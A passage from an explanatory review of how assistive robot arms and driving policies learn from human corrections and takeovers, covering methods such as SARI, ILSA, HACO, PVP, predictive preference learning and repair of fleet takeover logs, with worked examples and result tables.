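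In simulation, SARI's accuracy stayed roughly constant as it learned to reach for up to 20 positions, but its performance declined as the number of skills it learned, such as opening a drawer or pushing a bowl, grew to eight. Different skills pass through similar positions, where it is unclear which skill the user has started. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest using separate models for separate situations, such as cooking and eating.

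Users also change their behaviour as the arm improves. Once a user trusts the arm to open the fridge, she may let go of the joystick, leaving few commands in the recording for the arm to imitate. SARI suggests keeping only the recordings in which the user makes corrections, but it doesn't model this change in her behaviour.

### ILSA and the shelf that wasn't in the training data

SARI adds new tasks. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to improve an arm's performance on a task it already knows when the surroundings differ from those in training. Its system, ILSA, starts with 50 simulated trajectories per task, all straight-line movements between objects with no obstacles. ILSA then updates its policy after every use.

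Of the systems in this section, ILSA has the most explicit test for a correction:

1. It compares the direction of the user's push with the direction of the movement it has planned. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
2. If the similarity is above 0.5, meaning that the directions are less than 60 degrees apart, the arm carries out the planned movement.
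3. Otherwise the arm pauses briefly. If the user keeps pushing the same way, it carries out her command.

The pause helps to distinguish an accidental push from a deliberate correction, because a person whose hand jerked can relax it, while someone who means to correct the arm will keep pushing. It may work less well for a user with a long muscle spasm, who would keep pushing without meaning to, or for one who tires before the pause ends.

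ILSA straightens the arm's path after a user's correction and trains on the straightened version. Suppose the arm lifts a cup and hits a shelf that wasn't in its training data, so the user steers it down and out. A policy trained on the raw recording could learn to go up and then down again. ILSA instead trains on a straight line from the point where the arm began the faulty stretch to the point where the user stopped overriding it, on the assumption that the user would have preferred to go there directly. This removes the needless detour, but if the user had steered around a glass, the straight line might run through it.

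A single use provides very little data, and a network that trains on it alone may forget what it learned earlier. ILSA's network therefore produces two actions, one based on the positions of the arm and the objects, and the other based on those positions and the user's push. The arm carries out only the second. Recordings from real use train both actions, while the simulated trajectories continue to train the first. ILSA also updates only one part of the network. In a preliminary test by one of the researchers, the time for a cereal-pouring task fell from 55.2 to 35.6 seconds over four attempts. Versions that trained on the raw recordings, or updated the whole network, improved less.

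Twenty people who had never controlled a robot remotely then took part in the main study. They had to pour cereal from a cup that stood under a shelf and put a pill bottle into a drawer. All of them used plain joystick control. Ten also used ILSA, and the other ten used a version of ILSA that never updated. Everyone did each task four times with each method, with the objects in different places.

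With ILSA, the average time for the cereal task fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds after three attempts, and the time for the pill bottle task fell from 82.0 to 52.7 seconds. Part of that improvement could have come from practice, but on the fourth attempt, people using ILSA were significantly faster than the second group, who used the version that never updated, while the two groups were about equally fast with plain joystick control. Averaged over all four attempts, ILSA was 13% faster than plain control for the cereal and 51% faster for the pill bottle.

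These results show that a few corrections can teach an arm about one new obstacle, but not what happens after months of updates, when errors in the straightened trajectories could build up. Updating after every use also leaves no time to test each version, so an arm at home would still need fixed limits on force and speed.

### The timing of a correction as evidence about the goal

The timing of a user's correction can help show what she wants. If a robot arm is moving towards a red cup, someone who wants the blue one will probably correct it earlier if the cups are far apart than if they are side by side. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using corrections in which a person takes hold of a robot's gripper and moves it.

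They trained a neural network to predict when people would step in, given the robot's path and a possible goal. Its inputs describe the motion, for example how directly the robot is heading for that goal and how clearly its movement reveals where it is going. The network gives the probability that a correction has happened by each moment, and the increase from one moment to the next is the probability of a correction at that time. Bayes' rule then works backwards:

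P(goal | time of correction) ∝ P(time of correction | goal)

This assumes that all possible goals were equally likely beforehand. Suppose there are two objects, and the network predicts that 20% of people who want the blue cup would step in by 1.8 seconds and 50% by 2.2 seconds, so 30% would step in between those times. For people who want the other object, the figure is 10%. If the user steps in at 2 seconds, the blue cup is three times as likely as the other object, so its probability is 0.75 before she has moved the arm.

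Wang and colleagues found that timing improved early estimates of the goal when they combined it with where the person grasped the gripper and which way the movement began. Timing added little to learning the task's precise requirements when they already had the end point of the correction. An arm could therefore use timing to start moving towards the right cup sooner, but it would learn exactly how to hold the cup from the movement.

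When people intervene also depends on what they think of the robot. In earlier work by the same group, people tended to step in earlier when a robot seemed more competent, and some of those corrections were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues expected that growing trust would instead delay interventions in supervised driving. A model of intervention timing trained on one kind of machine may therefore predict poorly for another.

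It is harder to tell when a wheelchair user starts a correction, because she may be unable to grasp the gripper and her joystick input has no clear beginning. ILSA's pause could help identify the start. The software could record when her joystick input first differed from the planned movement and use that as the time of the correction.

### Movements that show the robot's guess

A user can correct a robot arm's wrong guess about her goal sooner if she can see which goal it is moving toward. When two cups are close together, the shortest paths to them look much the same at first. She can't tell which cup the arm is heading for, so she keeps steering even when it's the right one, and she notices a mistake only when the paths separate.

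Liu and colleagues' solution is to make the arm exaggerate. For each possible movement, the software calculates how much more typical it would be of someone heading for the inferred goal than of someone heading for the most similar alternative:

L = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most similar alternative)

It then chooses the movement with the highest value of λL + Q, where Q measures how close the movement brings the gripper to the inferred goal and λ is the weight given to clarity.

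With the two cups from the earlier example, a 1 cm step straight towards the blue cup brings the gripper 1 cm closer to it and 0.26 cm closer to the red one, so L is 0.74. A step directly to the left has an L of 1.2 but brings the gripper only 0.59 cm closer to the blue cup. If Q is the distance gained towards the blue cup, the scores with λ = 0.5 are 1.37 for the straight step and 1.19 for the sideways one. With λ = 2, they are 2.48 and 2.99, so the arm swings left. The detour takes a little longer but helps the user predict which cup the arm will reach for.

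The user's weight in the arbitration also depends on the probability of the inferred goal. The weight starts at a baseline and falls only when that probability is above a threshold, set at 0.6 in one example, and the gripper is getting close to the goal. Suppose the baseline is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.2. At a probability of 0.92, the confidence factor is (0.92 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. About halfway to the goal, the distance factor might be 0.5, so the user's weight would be 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.56.

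Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 people using a real robot arm. They report that participants understood the robot's guesses significantly better and put less effort into controlling it than with standard shared autonomy.

When the user lets go of the joystick, the arm takes full control, as Reddy and colleagues' copilot did when nobody was pressing a key. This is convenient if she lets go because she has seen that the arm is right. But a user with weak hands may also let go because she is tired or has lost her grip, and the arm would then carry on with the wrong cup.

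### Personal adaptation and the sense of control

One advantage of an arm that never changes is that its user can learn its faults. If it always stops 2 cm too far to the left, she can start correcting to the right before it gets there. Once an update removes the fault, the same habit takes the arm 2 cm too far to the right. If the arm updates frequently from her corrections, she could have to keep changing how she corrects it.

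The studies suggest that people accept some loss of control in return for useful help. Jonnavittula and colleagues cite surveys in which disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full automation and full manual control. In Tao and colleagues' study, people storing a pill bottle felt significantly more in control with ILSA than with plain joystick control, even though ILSA did part of the work. This may be because people who struggle to position a gripper don't feel much in control when they steer it alone. In the cereal task, ILSA reduced mental effort, but the difference in how much people felt in control wasn't significant.

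An assistive arm's predictability may depend more on how the user can override it than on how often its policy changes. The arm can learn a better route past a shelf each week and still respond to a sustained push in the same way. It is probably best to keep that response fixed and change the policy only between uses, and the user should know when the policy has changed.

Assistron (2026) keeps a vision-language-action model (a large policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements) frozen and uses the user's commands to steer how the model generates actions. This is the more predictable option, because engineers can test the model once and know that it won't change later. But the user's corrections affect only the current movement, so if the model misjudges her cupboard door today, she may have to make the same correction tomorrow.

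Almost none of the evidence about adaptation comes from people who need an assistive arm. The table covers the user studies of the two copilots, SARI and ILSA.

| Study | Participants | Did the system learn from their input? | Identified as disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 12 | Yes | 0 |
| Reddy and colleagues, real drone | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Schaff and Walter, Lunar Lander | 16 | No | 0 |
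| Schaff and Walter, simulated drone | 16 | No | 0 |
| SARI, reaching and drawer | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| SARI, kitchen tasks | 10 | No | 0 |
| SARI, remote pilot test | 1 | No | 1 |
| ILSA | 20 | Yes, for 10 of them | 0 |

These studies had 89 participants, counting each study separately, and the papers identify one of them as disabled. This person regularly uses a wheelchair-mounted arm and controlled SARI's arm over a live video link, using a wheelchair joystick to click on-screen buttons. The participant completed six runs in an hour and spent a smaller share of the time steering with SARI than without help. But the robot had learned both tasks from experts, so no robot in these studies learned from the corrections of a person identified as disabled.

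The input device affects what looks like a correction. ILSA's participants used a gamepad with two sticks, which can command all three directions at once. Suppose the arm plans to move 1 cm left, 2 cm forward and 2 cm up, and a user with a sip-and-puff device can command only one direction at a time. If she starts with left, her command has a cosine similarity of 1/3 with the plan, below ILSA's threshold of 0.5. The arm pauses and then treats her command as a disagreement, although she wants to go to the same place. ILSA's training discourages plans that differ from the user's input, which should make such cases rarer, but the simulated users in that training pushed in all three directions at once.

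## How is a driving policy trained with a human supervisor taking over?

A takeover in a car has a clearer beginning than a correction on an assistive arm, so a policy can train on it within seconds while the supervisor stays ready to take over again. However, the policy drives the car between takeovers, before its training is finished.

### A reward for distance driven

In 2018 a two-seater electric car learned to follow a lane on a 250-metre private road from one camera and its safety driver's takeovers. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, started with an untrained neural network that received the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. Training consisted of short attempts:

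1. The policy drives, with random noise added to its commands so that it tries different actions.
2. At each step it earns a reward equal to its forward speed, so the total reward reflects the distance driven.
3. When the car leaves the lane and can't recover, the safety driver takes over and the attempt ends.
4. While she drives the car back to the middle of the lane, the onboard computer updates the policy, which takes about 25 seconds.

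The table shows the best result for each policy on the test route.

| Policy | Training attempts | Training time | Takeovers in 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 37 min | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 15 min | 0 |

In the compressed version, a second network learned to summarise each image as a short list of numbers. This made little difference in a simulator but helped a lot on the real road, where the images were more complicated.

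Some attempts ended for reasons unrelated to the policy's driving, usually because another driver wanted to use the road. The team then deleted the attempt and restored the policy to its earlier state. Otherwise, the policy would have learned that whatever it did just before the other car arrived was a mistake.

This reward can teach a car to stay on the road without a map or a definition of a lane. It also encourages the car to move, since standing still earns no reward. A penalty for takeovers alone, as in RLIF, doesn't encourage movement.

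However, the reward doesn't depend on reaching a destination. Kendall and colleagues note that a policy could learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in the UK, which crosses oncoming traffic. Nor does the reward encourage smooth driving, because jerky and smooth driving receive the same reward if the safety driver tolerates both. The reward also provides less information as the car improves. A car that needs a takeover every 100 miles could drive this road about 640 times between takeovers.

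The method also ignores how the safety driver steers after she takes over, so the policy has to learn the right action by trial and error even though she has just demonstrated it.

### Learning values from takeovers

Human-AI copilot optimisation (HACO) trains a driving policy using the supervisor's actions, without a task reward. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) train a network to estimate a proxy value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. At every step of a takeover, training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action the policy proposed.

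Proxy value propagation (PVP), a later method from the same group, gives the two actions fixed targets. As *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* describes it, training minimises two losses:

at takeover steps: (Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, policy's action) + 1)²

at all steps: (Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))²

The second loss is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of an action to match the value of what follows it. The car carried out action a, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the best action in that state, which the software takes to be the policy's own choice. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. These methods have no reward, so they leave out the current step's reward that the formula usually adds, and all the values ultimately come from the takeovers.

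Suppose a car drifts towards the kerb in steps 1 and 2. At step 3 the policy proposes to continue straight on, and the supervisor steers left instead. With γ = 0.9 and training that matches the targets exactly, the values are:

| Action | Value if the policy would go straight on at step 3 | Value if it would steer left at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, straight on | −1 | −1 |
| Step 3, steer left | +1 | +1 |
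| Step 2, drift | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Step 1, drift | −0.81 | +0.81 |

Early in training, the policy would still go straight on at step 3, so the drift gets a low value. This pushes the policy to avoid the drift, although nobody labelled steps 1 and 2. Once the policy has learned to steer left at step 3, the same drift gets a high value because it leads to a state with a highly valued action. The middle of the lane may have a value close to zero if the supervisor never takes over there.

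A policy can exploit the proxy value if it is trained on that alone. When Li and colleagues tried this, the policy drove straight towards the edge of the road, where a human had always taken over during training. HACO therefore has a second network that estimates the future cost of interventions, and the policy maximises the proxy value minus this cost. The policy also gets a small bonus for varying its actions, which encourages exploration.

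The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover:

cost = 1 − cosine similarity of the policy's action and the human's

Suppose the policy chooses a steering value of 0.3 (to the right) and an acceleration of 0.4, and the supervisor chooses −0.3 and 0.4. The similarity is 0.28, so the cost is 0.72. If she takes over late, when the policy is already steering back at −0.2, the cost is only about 0.02. With a fixed cost of 1 for every takeover, the policy would get the full penalty even though it was already correcting its steering. When the researchers tried a fixed cost, the trained car didn't move, and the same thing happened in the HAIM-DRL experiments.

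### How well HACO drove

Li and colleagues tested HACO in the simulator MetaDrive, on roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The policy's inputs were the car's own motion, directions to the destination and 240 lidar-like distance measurements, but no images. One person supervised each training run, which lasted about 50 minutes, and the researchers repeated the training three times.

The person controlled the car for about 28% of the 30,000 training steps. In new scenes without supervision, the policy trained with HACO reached its destination 83% of the time, with an average of 0.79 collisions per drive. A human driver succeeded 98% of the time, with 0.16 collisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward had a similar success rate, 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

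HG-DAgger succeeded 4% of the time after 50,000 steps, and IWR 64%, though the researchers trained each only once. HACO's success rate fell to 40% in a single run in which the supervisor took over less often and drove for longer each time. HACO's policies tended to drive slowly and give way too often, probably because supervisors usually slowed the car down to rescue it.

In a second simulator, CARLA, HACO's policy took as input a top-down image with the road and other objects marked in colour. After 8,000 steps it reached the destination 35% of the time, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning after 500,000 steps. It had about 12 safety violations per drive, compared with 81 for ordinary reinforcement learning. HACO can therefore learn quickly from images, but a 35% success rate doesn't show that it can learn to drive well from them.

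### Extending a takeover into the future

If the supervisor takes over early, when the car is still 90 cm from the kerb, the policy gets an example of what to do at that distance but none at 70 cm. The car may soon get that close when the policy drives alone. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted states.

Before the car acts, the software calculates where the car would go if it repeated the policy's current action for 10 steps, or one second. The supervisor sees this path on the screen as a row of dots and takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road. At each step of the takeover, the software records that her action is better than the policy's in the current state and in the next L predicted states, where L is the preference horizon. With L = 4, each step of human control produces five comparisons.

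The policy then trains on a preference loss and a behaviour-cloning loss. For each comparison, the preference loss is:

−log σ(β log π(human's action | s) − β log π(policy's action | s))

Here π is the probability the policy gives to an action, σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If the policy is three times as likely to continue straight on as to steer left, the loss is 0.75. If the probabilities are reversed, the loss is 0.64. Training lowers the loss, so it makes steering left more likely.

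The software treats the supervisor's current action as correct in the predicted states too, without checking with her. If the car drifts at 0.5 m/s, it will be 70 cm from the kerb after 0.4 seconds, and her gentle turn is probably still suitable. After one second it will be 40 cm away and may need a sharper turn. A longer prediction horizon therefore covers more dangerous states but is more likely to pair them with the wrong correction.

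Cai and colleagues derive a bound that reflects this trade-off. The gap between the human's performance and the policy's is at most proportional to

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

when β is small enough. ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how far the recorded preferences differ from correct ones, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits. A longer horizon tends to reduce δ_dist but increase δ_pref. In the driving tests, success peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds. The best horizon depends on the task, and the researchers used L = 6 for a simulated arm that fitted a ring over a cylinder.

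Five university students with driving licences took part in the MetaDrive experiments. The policy received 259 numbers describing the car and its surroundings. Every method in this table trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 29% | 76% |
| PVP | 49% | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 32% | 45% |
| IWR | 52% | 23% |
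| HACO | 63% | 11% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 69% | 1% |

HACO's 11% doesn't contradict its earlier 83%, which took three times as many steps. The table mainly shows which methods learn quickly.

Predictive preference learning also led when Cai and colleagues used a program as the supervisor, with the same prediction-based takeover rule for every method. It reached 80% success after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56% after 10,000. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to come only from showing the supervisor the predicted path, which could help her time her takeovers. In another test with the program, success fell to 36% when the policy was trained to copy the corrections in the predicted states without comparing them with its own actions. Training therefore seems to require both the better and the worse action in each comparison.

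### PVP4Real on physical robots

PVP4Real adds behaviour cloning to PVP, which keeps the policy close to what the supervisor did. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* tested it on a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. Each policy trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, with about 7 minutes of human supervision.

In the harder task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor 2.5 metres wide using only colour and depth images. The researchers compared its policy with one cloned from the same amount of human control and ran 20 trials of each test.

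| Corridor test | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Drive along an empty corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoid a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 100% | 60% |

The cloned policy often got stuck facing a wall, a situation that its demonstrations rarely covered.

In the other task, both robots had to follow a person, using only the position and size of a box that detection software drew around the person. When the person turned sharply, the cloned policy on the four-legged robot lost them in all 20 trials, while the PVP4Real policy kept up every time. Neither policy had trained on sharp turns, but PVP4Real's training had included recoveries after the robot nearly lost sight of the person.

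These tests show that learning from takeovers can work despite real camera noise and control delays. However, even a perfect score in 20 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, which may be tolerable for a slow robot in a corridor but not for a car that has to stop for pedestrians.

### Does the supervisor have to be an expert?

Most of these experiments involved only a few supervisors, but Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, recruited 40 people for a driving simulator with a real steering wheel. The policy controlled only the steering and received images of 45 by 80 pixels, with each pixel already labeled by object type. Turning the wheel more than 5 degrees gave the person full control, which returned to the policy once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

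Unlike HACO and PVP, this method has a hand-written reward for avoiding collisions and driving smoothly, with a penalty at the first step of each takeover. It also trains the policy to copy the human, giving more weight to the human's actions when its value network scores them above the policy's own. A clumsy correction therefore has little effect if the network scores it low. The weight on copying shrinks as training continues, since the policy should need less guidance.

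Ten people steered for 25.0% of the steps when they watched the policy throughout training. They also trained policies with the screens off for 70 of every 100 attempts, so they could intervene only in the other 30. They then steered for 14.9% of the steps and found the work less tiring, and the final policies earned similar rewards. Wu's policy could learn from its task reward while nobody was watching. HACO has no such reward, which may explain why it did poorly with less frequent takeovers.

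The researchers also found no significant difference between policies trained by people with and without practice in the simulator, or with and without a driving licence. The groups were small, though, with five people in each licence group, and the policies trained by people with practice earned higher average rewards (−0.21 compared with −0.48). The study shows that beginners can be useful teachers, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for experts.

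In five new traffic scenarios, the policy completed every test drive. DAgger and reinforcement learning without human help each completed 84.6%. A version that gave human actions a fixed weight completed 65.3%, which suggests that the weight given to each correction matters.

### Online behaviour cloning

It is also possible to start with a driving model that already works and train a smaller one to correct it. *Learning from Human Driving* does this in CARLA with images from three simulated cameras and measurements of the car's motion. People take over with a keyboard when the car makes a mistake. A small network learns to imitate their actions and to estimate the probability P that a takeover is needed. The car then combines the two models:

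action = P × imitated human action + (1 − P) × original model's action

This is the linear blend from shared autonomy, with a network in place of the human. It works when both actions are versions of the same manoeuvre, but if one model steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average could send the car straight into it.

The researchers added the small network to three existing driving models and tested each on long, short and very short routes. The driving score, which combines route completion with a score for obeying traffic rules, rose in every case, including from 27.0 to 35.6 for the best model on the long routes. On the long routes, however, the rule score fell for all three models, from 0.72 to 0.65 for the best one. The cars got further there but broke more rules or committed more serious violations, although the paper reports fewer violations overall.

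Training on a small amount of human data could also make driving worse. With at most 1,500 frames of human control, the best model scored slightly lower than the original model on the long and short routes, possibly because the network had too few examples to learn to predict when a takeover was needed. A company that retrained a car's driving policy after its first few takeovers would take the same risk.

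### What carries over to public roads?

The experiments differ most in what the policy could see and how much the humans had to do.

| Experiment | Policy's input | Supervisors | Human control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues, real car | Real camera, speed, steering angle | A safety driver | Takeover ended each attempt | 250 m without a takeover |
| HACO, MetaDrive | Distances and vehicle state | One per run | 28% of steps | 83% success, 0.79 collisions per drive |
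| HACO, CARLA | Labelled view from above | One | – | 35% success, 12 violations per drive |
| Predictive preference learning, MetaDrive | 259 numbers | Five | 29% of steps | 76% success |
| PVP4Real, real corridor | Real colour and depth images | – | About 7 minutes of supervision | 85–100% success |
| Wu and colleagues, simulator | Labelled images | 40 | 15–25% of steps | All test drives completed |
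| *Learning from Human Driving*, CARLA | Simulated camera images | – | – | 55% of the long routes completed |

Only Kendall's car and the corridor robot learned from real images, and neither had to deal with ordinary traffic. The simulators' labelled images remove much of the difficulty because they already distinguish a pedestrian from a nearby shadow. On a real road, a learned perception system has to make that distinction in rain and glare, and its mistakes affect both how the policy acts and what the policy learns from a takeover.

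Traffic also makes prediction harder. For cars outside a simulator, Cai and colleagues propose a simple physical model that predicts the car's own path and assumes all other traffic is stationary. In MetaDrive, using this model lowered the success rate only slightly, from 81% to 78%. But if the car ahead brakes on a motorway, the predicted path could look safe until it is too late to take over, and the comparisons would then describe situations that never occur.

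The greatest obstacle is that a half-trained policy is dangerous. HACO committed 30 safety violations in about 50 minutes of training, or about one every 100 seconds, even with a person watching for them. That is very few for reinforcement learning, and a simulator can be reset after each one, but on a public road any violation could injure someone.

Kendall and colleagues could train in the real world because their car drove slowly. An attempt ended if the 500 kg car exceeded 10 km/h. At that speed it has about 1,900 J of kinetic energy, compared with 900,000 J for a typical car on a motorway. If the safety driver took 1.14 seconds to react, the average for test drivers, the car would travel about 3 metres at 10 km/h and 34 metres at 30 m/s. Random steering noise is therefore a useful way to explore at 10 km/h but unacceptable at 30 m/s.

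The early stages of training therefore belong in a simulator or on a closed track. Once a policy drives competently, people can refine it with far fewer takeovers. In another experiment, also run in a simulator, Wu and colleagues had 15 people guide an already trained policy for only ten attempts. Over the next 20 unguided attempts, it earned a higher average reward than policies refined with two older methods. On public roads, a company can keep the policy in the car fixed while collecting takeovers, and do the training elsewhere.

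## How can takeover logs from cars on the road improve a driving model?

When a company does its training away from the road, a driver can correct her car on Monday and find it making the same mistake on Tuesday. Her correction gets back to the car only through a new software release. The full cycle has six steps:

1. A fixed model drives while a person supervises.
2. The person takes over, and the car saves a recording of the time around that moment.
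3. The company collects the recordings and removes the damaged or irrelevant ones.
4. Engineers retrain a copy of the model on the rest.
5. They test the new version.
6. If it passes, they release it to the fleet, and the cycle starts again.

### What manufacturers have documented

Car makers' engineers have described parts of this cycle in research papers. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), one of whom lists an address at the Chinese manufacturer Changan, collected takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each takeover triggers a recording of the sensor data, the model's plans and the driver's response, from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after. After the team removed recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, 11,162 remained, or about 186 hours of driving. The 10,000 cars in the earlier example,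 with 3,000 takeovers a day, would record that many in four days.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues, including some from the manufacturer Dongfeng, describe the whole cycle for automated buses in *DTCCL* (2025). Once the buses have uploaded enough recordings, a cloud server retrains the planner, the part of the software that chooses the path. The new planner has to pass tests on ordinary driving and on past disengagements. If it fails, the buses keep the old planner and continue recording.

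Neither paper gives the time from a takeover to the release of an updated model. Both tested their retrained models only in simulation, so there are no results for how an updated fleet performed on the road. Repeated cycles of feedback and retraining may still be uncommon. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers mostly use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single round of further training.

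More data can make a driving policy worse, so a fleet has to rely on the test in step 5 unless its training method guarantees against this. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method designed to guarantee that further training never lowers performance. In simulations and on an experimental vehicle, the method matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage.

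### Why drivers take over

Step 3 is difficult because a takeover doesn't always mean that the model was wrong. In a field study by Schwager, Grimm and others (2024), people drove on real roads with a production system that controls only the car's speed, and noted their reason for each intervention. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. In most interventions, the system was working as designed and other traffic played no part, but the driver wanted a different speed in a curve, at a turn or near a speed limit sign. Drivers who made more of these optional interventions were less satisfied with the system.

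Further analysis of the same data showed that drivers intervened at particular places. A driver might press the accelerator in the same two curves of her commute every day but not in similar curves elsewhere. A general preference for faster cornering wouldn't explain this pattern.

Yang and colleagues also found that many bus disengagements were unrelated to the planner's quality, so they replayed every disengagement in simulation and kept the 756 in which the original planner consistently failed. But replay can only confirm failures that the simulator measures. If a driver took over because the bus was braking too sharply for standing passengers, a collision check would miss the problem.

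In Ren and colleagues' recordings, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation, such as failing to follow a right turn on the route. Another 33.5% involved lane changes, and 22.3% involved avoiding obstacles. The rest mostly concerned braking and traffic signals. These categories describe the situation but don't show whether the driver was right to intervene. A driver may take over during a lane change because the car is about to cut someone off or because she is tired of waiting for a gap.

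The mix of reasons for takeovers also depends on the system. Drivers in the 2024 study steered the car themselves, so they had no automated lane changes to object to. Some takeovers, including many that Wang and Zhou left out, are simply the end of a stretch of automated driving.

### What a raw log teaches

Many driving models plan a path for the next few seconds, and engineers train them to predict the path the car took in a recording. Around a takeover, the recorded path includes both the model's driving and the human's.

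Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps into the road ahead. The model doesn't slow down, and the driver brakes 4 seconds later. In the 6 seconds recorded after the pedestrian steps out, the car continues at 10 m/s for 40 metres and then brakes hard. A model that copies this path learns to repeat both its own mistake and the driver's late reaction.

A needless takeover causes a different problem, because copying it would train the model to give up a sound plan. For example, if the model sensibly waits behind a cyclist and an impatient driver takes over to pass, the recorded path shows the car waiting briefly and then swinging out.

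*Learning from Delayed Interventions* handled late interventions by asking supervisors to grade their own delays, which is impractical for thousands of car owners. Ren and colleagues instead try to work out from the recording what the car should have done earlier.

### How Ren and colleagues repair the log

The model receives images from seven cameras and point clouds from lidar. Ten times a second, it produces 32 possible paths for the next 6 seconds and selects one. The car drives only the beginning of that path before the next set arrives.

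The method starts by building a list of alternatives to the recorded path. Five of them are copies of the human correction, shifted earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now and Δ is the shift, the new path is:

shifted position at time s = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

Subtracting p(Δ) makes the path start at the car's current position. In the pedestrian example, a 2-second shift makes the car brake after 20 metres instead of 40. The recording continues long enough after the takeover to fill in the end of the path.

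Shifting works well for braking but can fail for turns, because the shifted path may no longer line up with the road. At 10 m/s, a car that starts a right turn 2 seconds early starts it 20 metres before the junction. Ren and colleagues show shifted paths that leave the road during a right turn at night and on a sharply curved ramp. They replace a shifted path with a random variation of the recorded path if its starting speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 m/s, or its heading differs from the car's by more than 30 degrees.

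The other alternatives come from the model's 32 plans. The software keeps each plan and makes three variations of it by randomly stretching or shrinking it, separately in the forward and sideways directions. A plan to go 40 metres forward and 2 metres left might become 30 metres forward and 3 metres left. These alternatives are useful when the human correction was unnecessary or doesn't fit the road at an earlier moment. With the recorded path included, the list has 32 + 96 + 5 + 1 = 134 candidates.

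A separate neural network, the scorer, then gives each candidate a score for how desirable it is in that scene. It learns from two kinds of driving:

- **Ordinary automated driving and human driving after a takeover.** The scorer learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the car did.
- **The 6 seconds before a takeover.** This lesson counts only a tenth as much, and the scorer also receives a penalty for rating the recorded path above the alternatives.

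The penalty is:

log(1 + exp(score of recorded path − average score of alternatives))

The average here is the logarithm of the mean of the exponentiated scores, which gives high scores more weight. The penalty is 1.31 if the recorded path scores 2 and the alternatives average 1, and 0.31 if those scores are reversed.

The recording doesn't show which alternative path would have been best. The penalty only makes the scorer less likely to favor the recorded path, and the scorer has to score the other paths using what it has learned from ordinary driving. The penalty doesn't apply to the model's own plans, because the car never completed any of them and a plan may have been sound even though the driver took over.

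The best candidate path replaces the recorded path as the training target only if the moment falls within 6 seconds before a takeover and the candidate scores more than 0.1 points higher. In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced 34.39% of the targets in that window.

Finally, the engineers retrain the two parts of the model that generate the 32 plans and select one. The rest, including perception, stays frozen. The scorer doesn't run in the car, so the new model needs no more computing power than the old one.

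### How well the repaired logs worked

Ren and colleagues tested the resulting model on 596 scenes from takeover recordings kept out of training. They rebuilt each scene with 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns recordings into a moving three-dimensional scene. A simulator could then generate new camera images and lidar data when the model drove a different path from the recorded one. A run succeeded if the model produced valid paths and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb.

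The comparison included several other ways to use the same logs. Direct imitation copies the recorded paths. Post-optimisation adjusts them to suit cost functions and constraints set in advance. Rule-based selection uses fixed rules to choose among candidate paths, and reward fine-tuning trains the planning part directly to produce paths that the scorer rates highly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

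| Method | Another car cuts in | Oncoming traffic | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Junction | Unprotected left turn | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 86.94 | 61.40 | 40.82 | 67.72 | 42.55 | 70.87 |
| Direct imitation | 84.90 | 78.95 | 38.78 | 74.07 | 63.83 | 75.30 |
| Post-optimisation | 81.63 | 84.21 | 40.82 | 70.90 | 42.55 | 71.89 |
| Rule-based selection | 86.12 | 75.44 | 48.98 | 71.43 | 59.57 | 75.13 |
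| Reward fine-tuning | 88.16 | 73.68 | 36.73 | 76.72 | 70.21 | 77.34 |
| Repaired logs | 92.65 | 82.46 | 51.02 | 77.25 | 72.34 | 81.60 |

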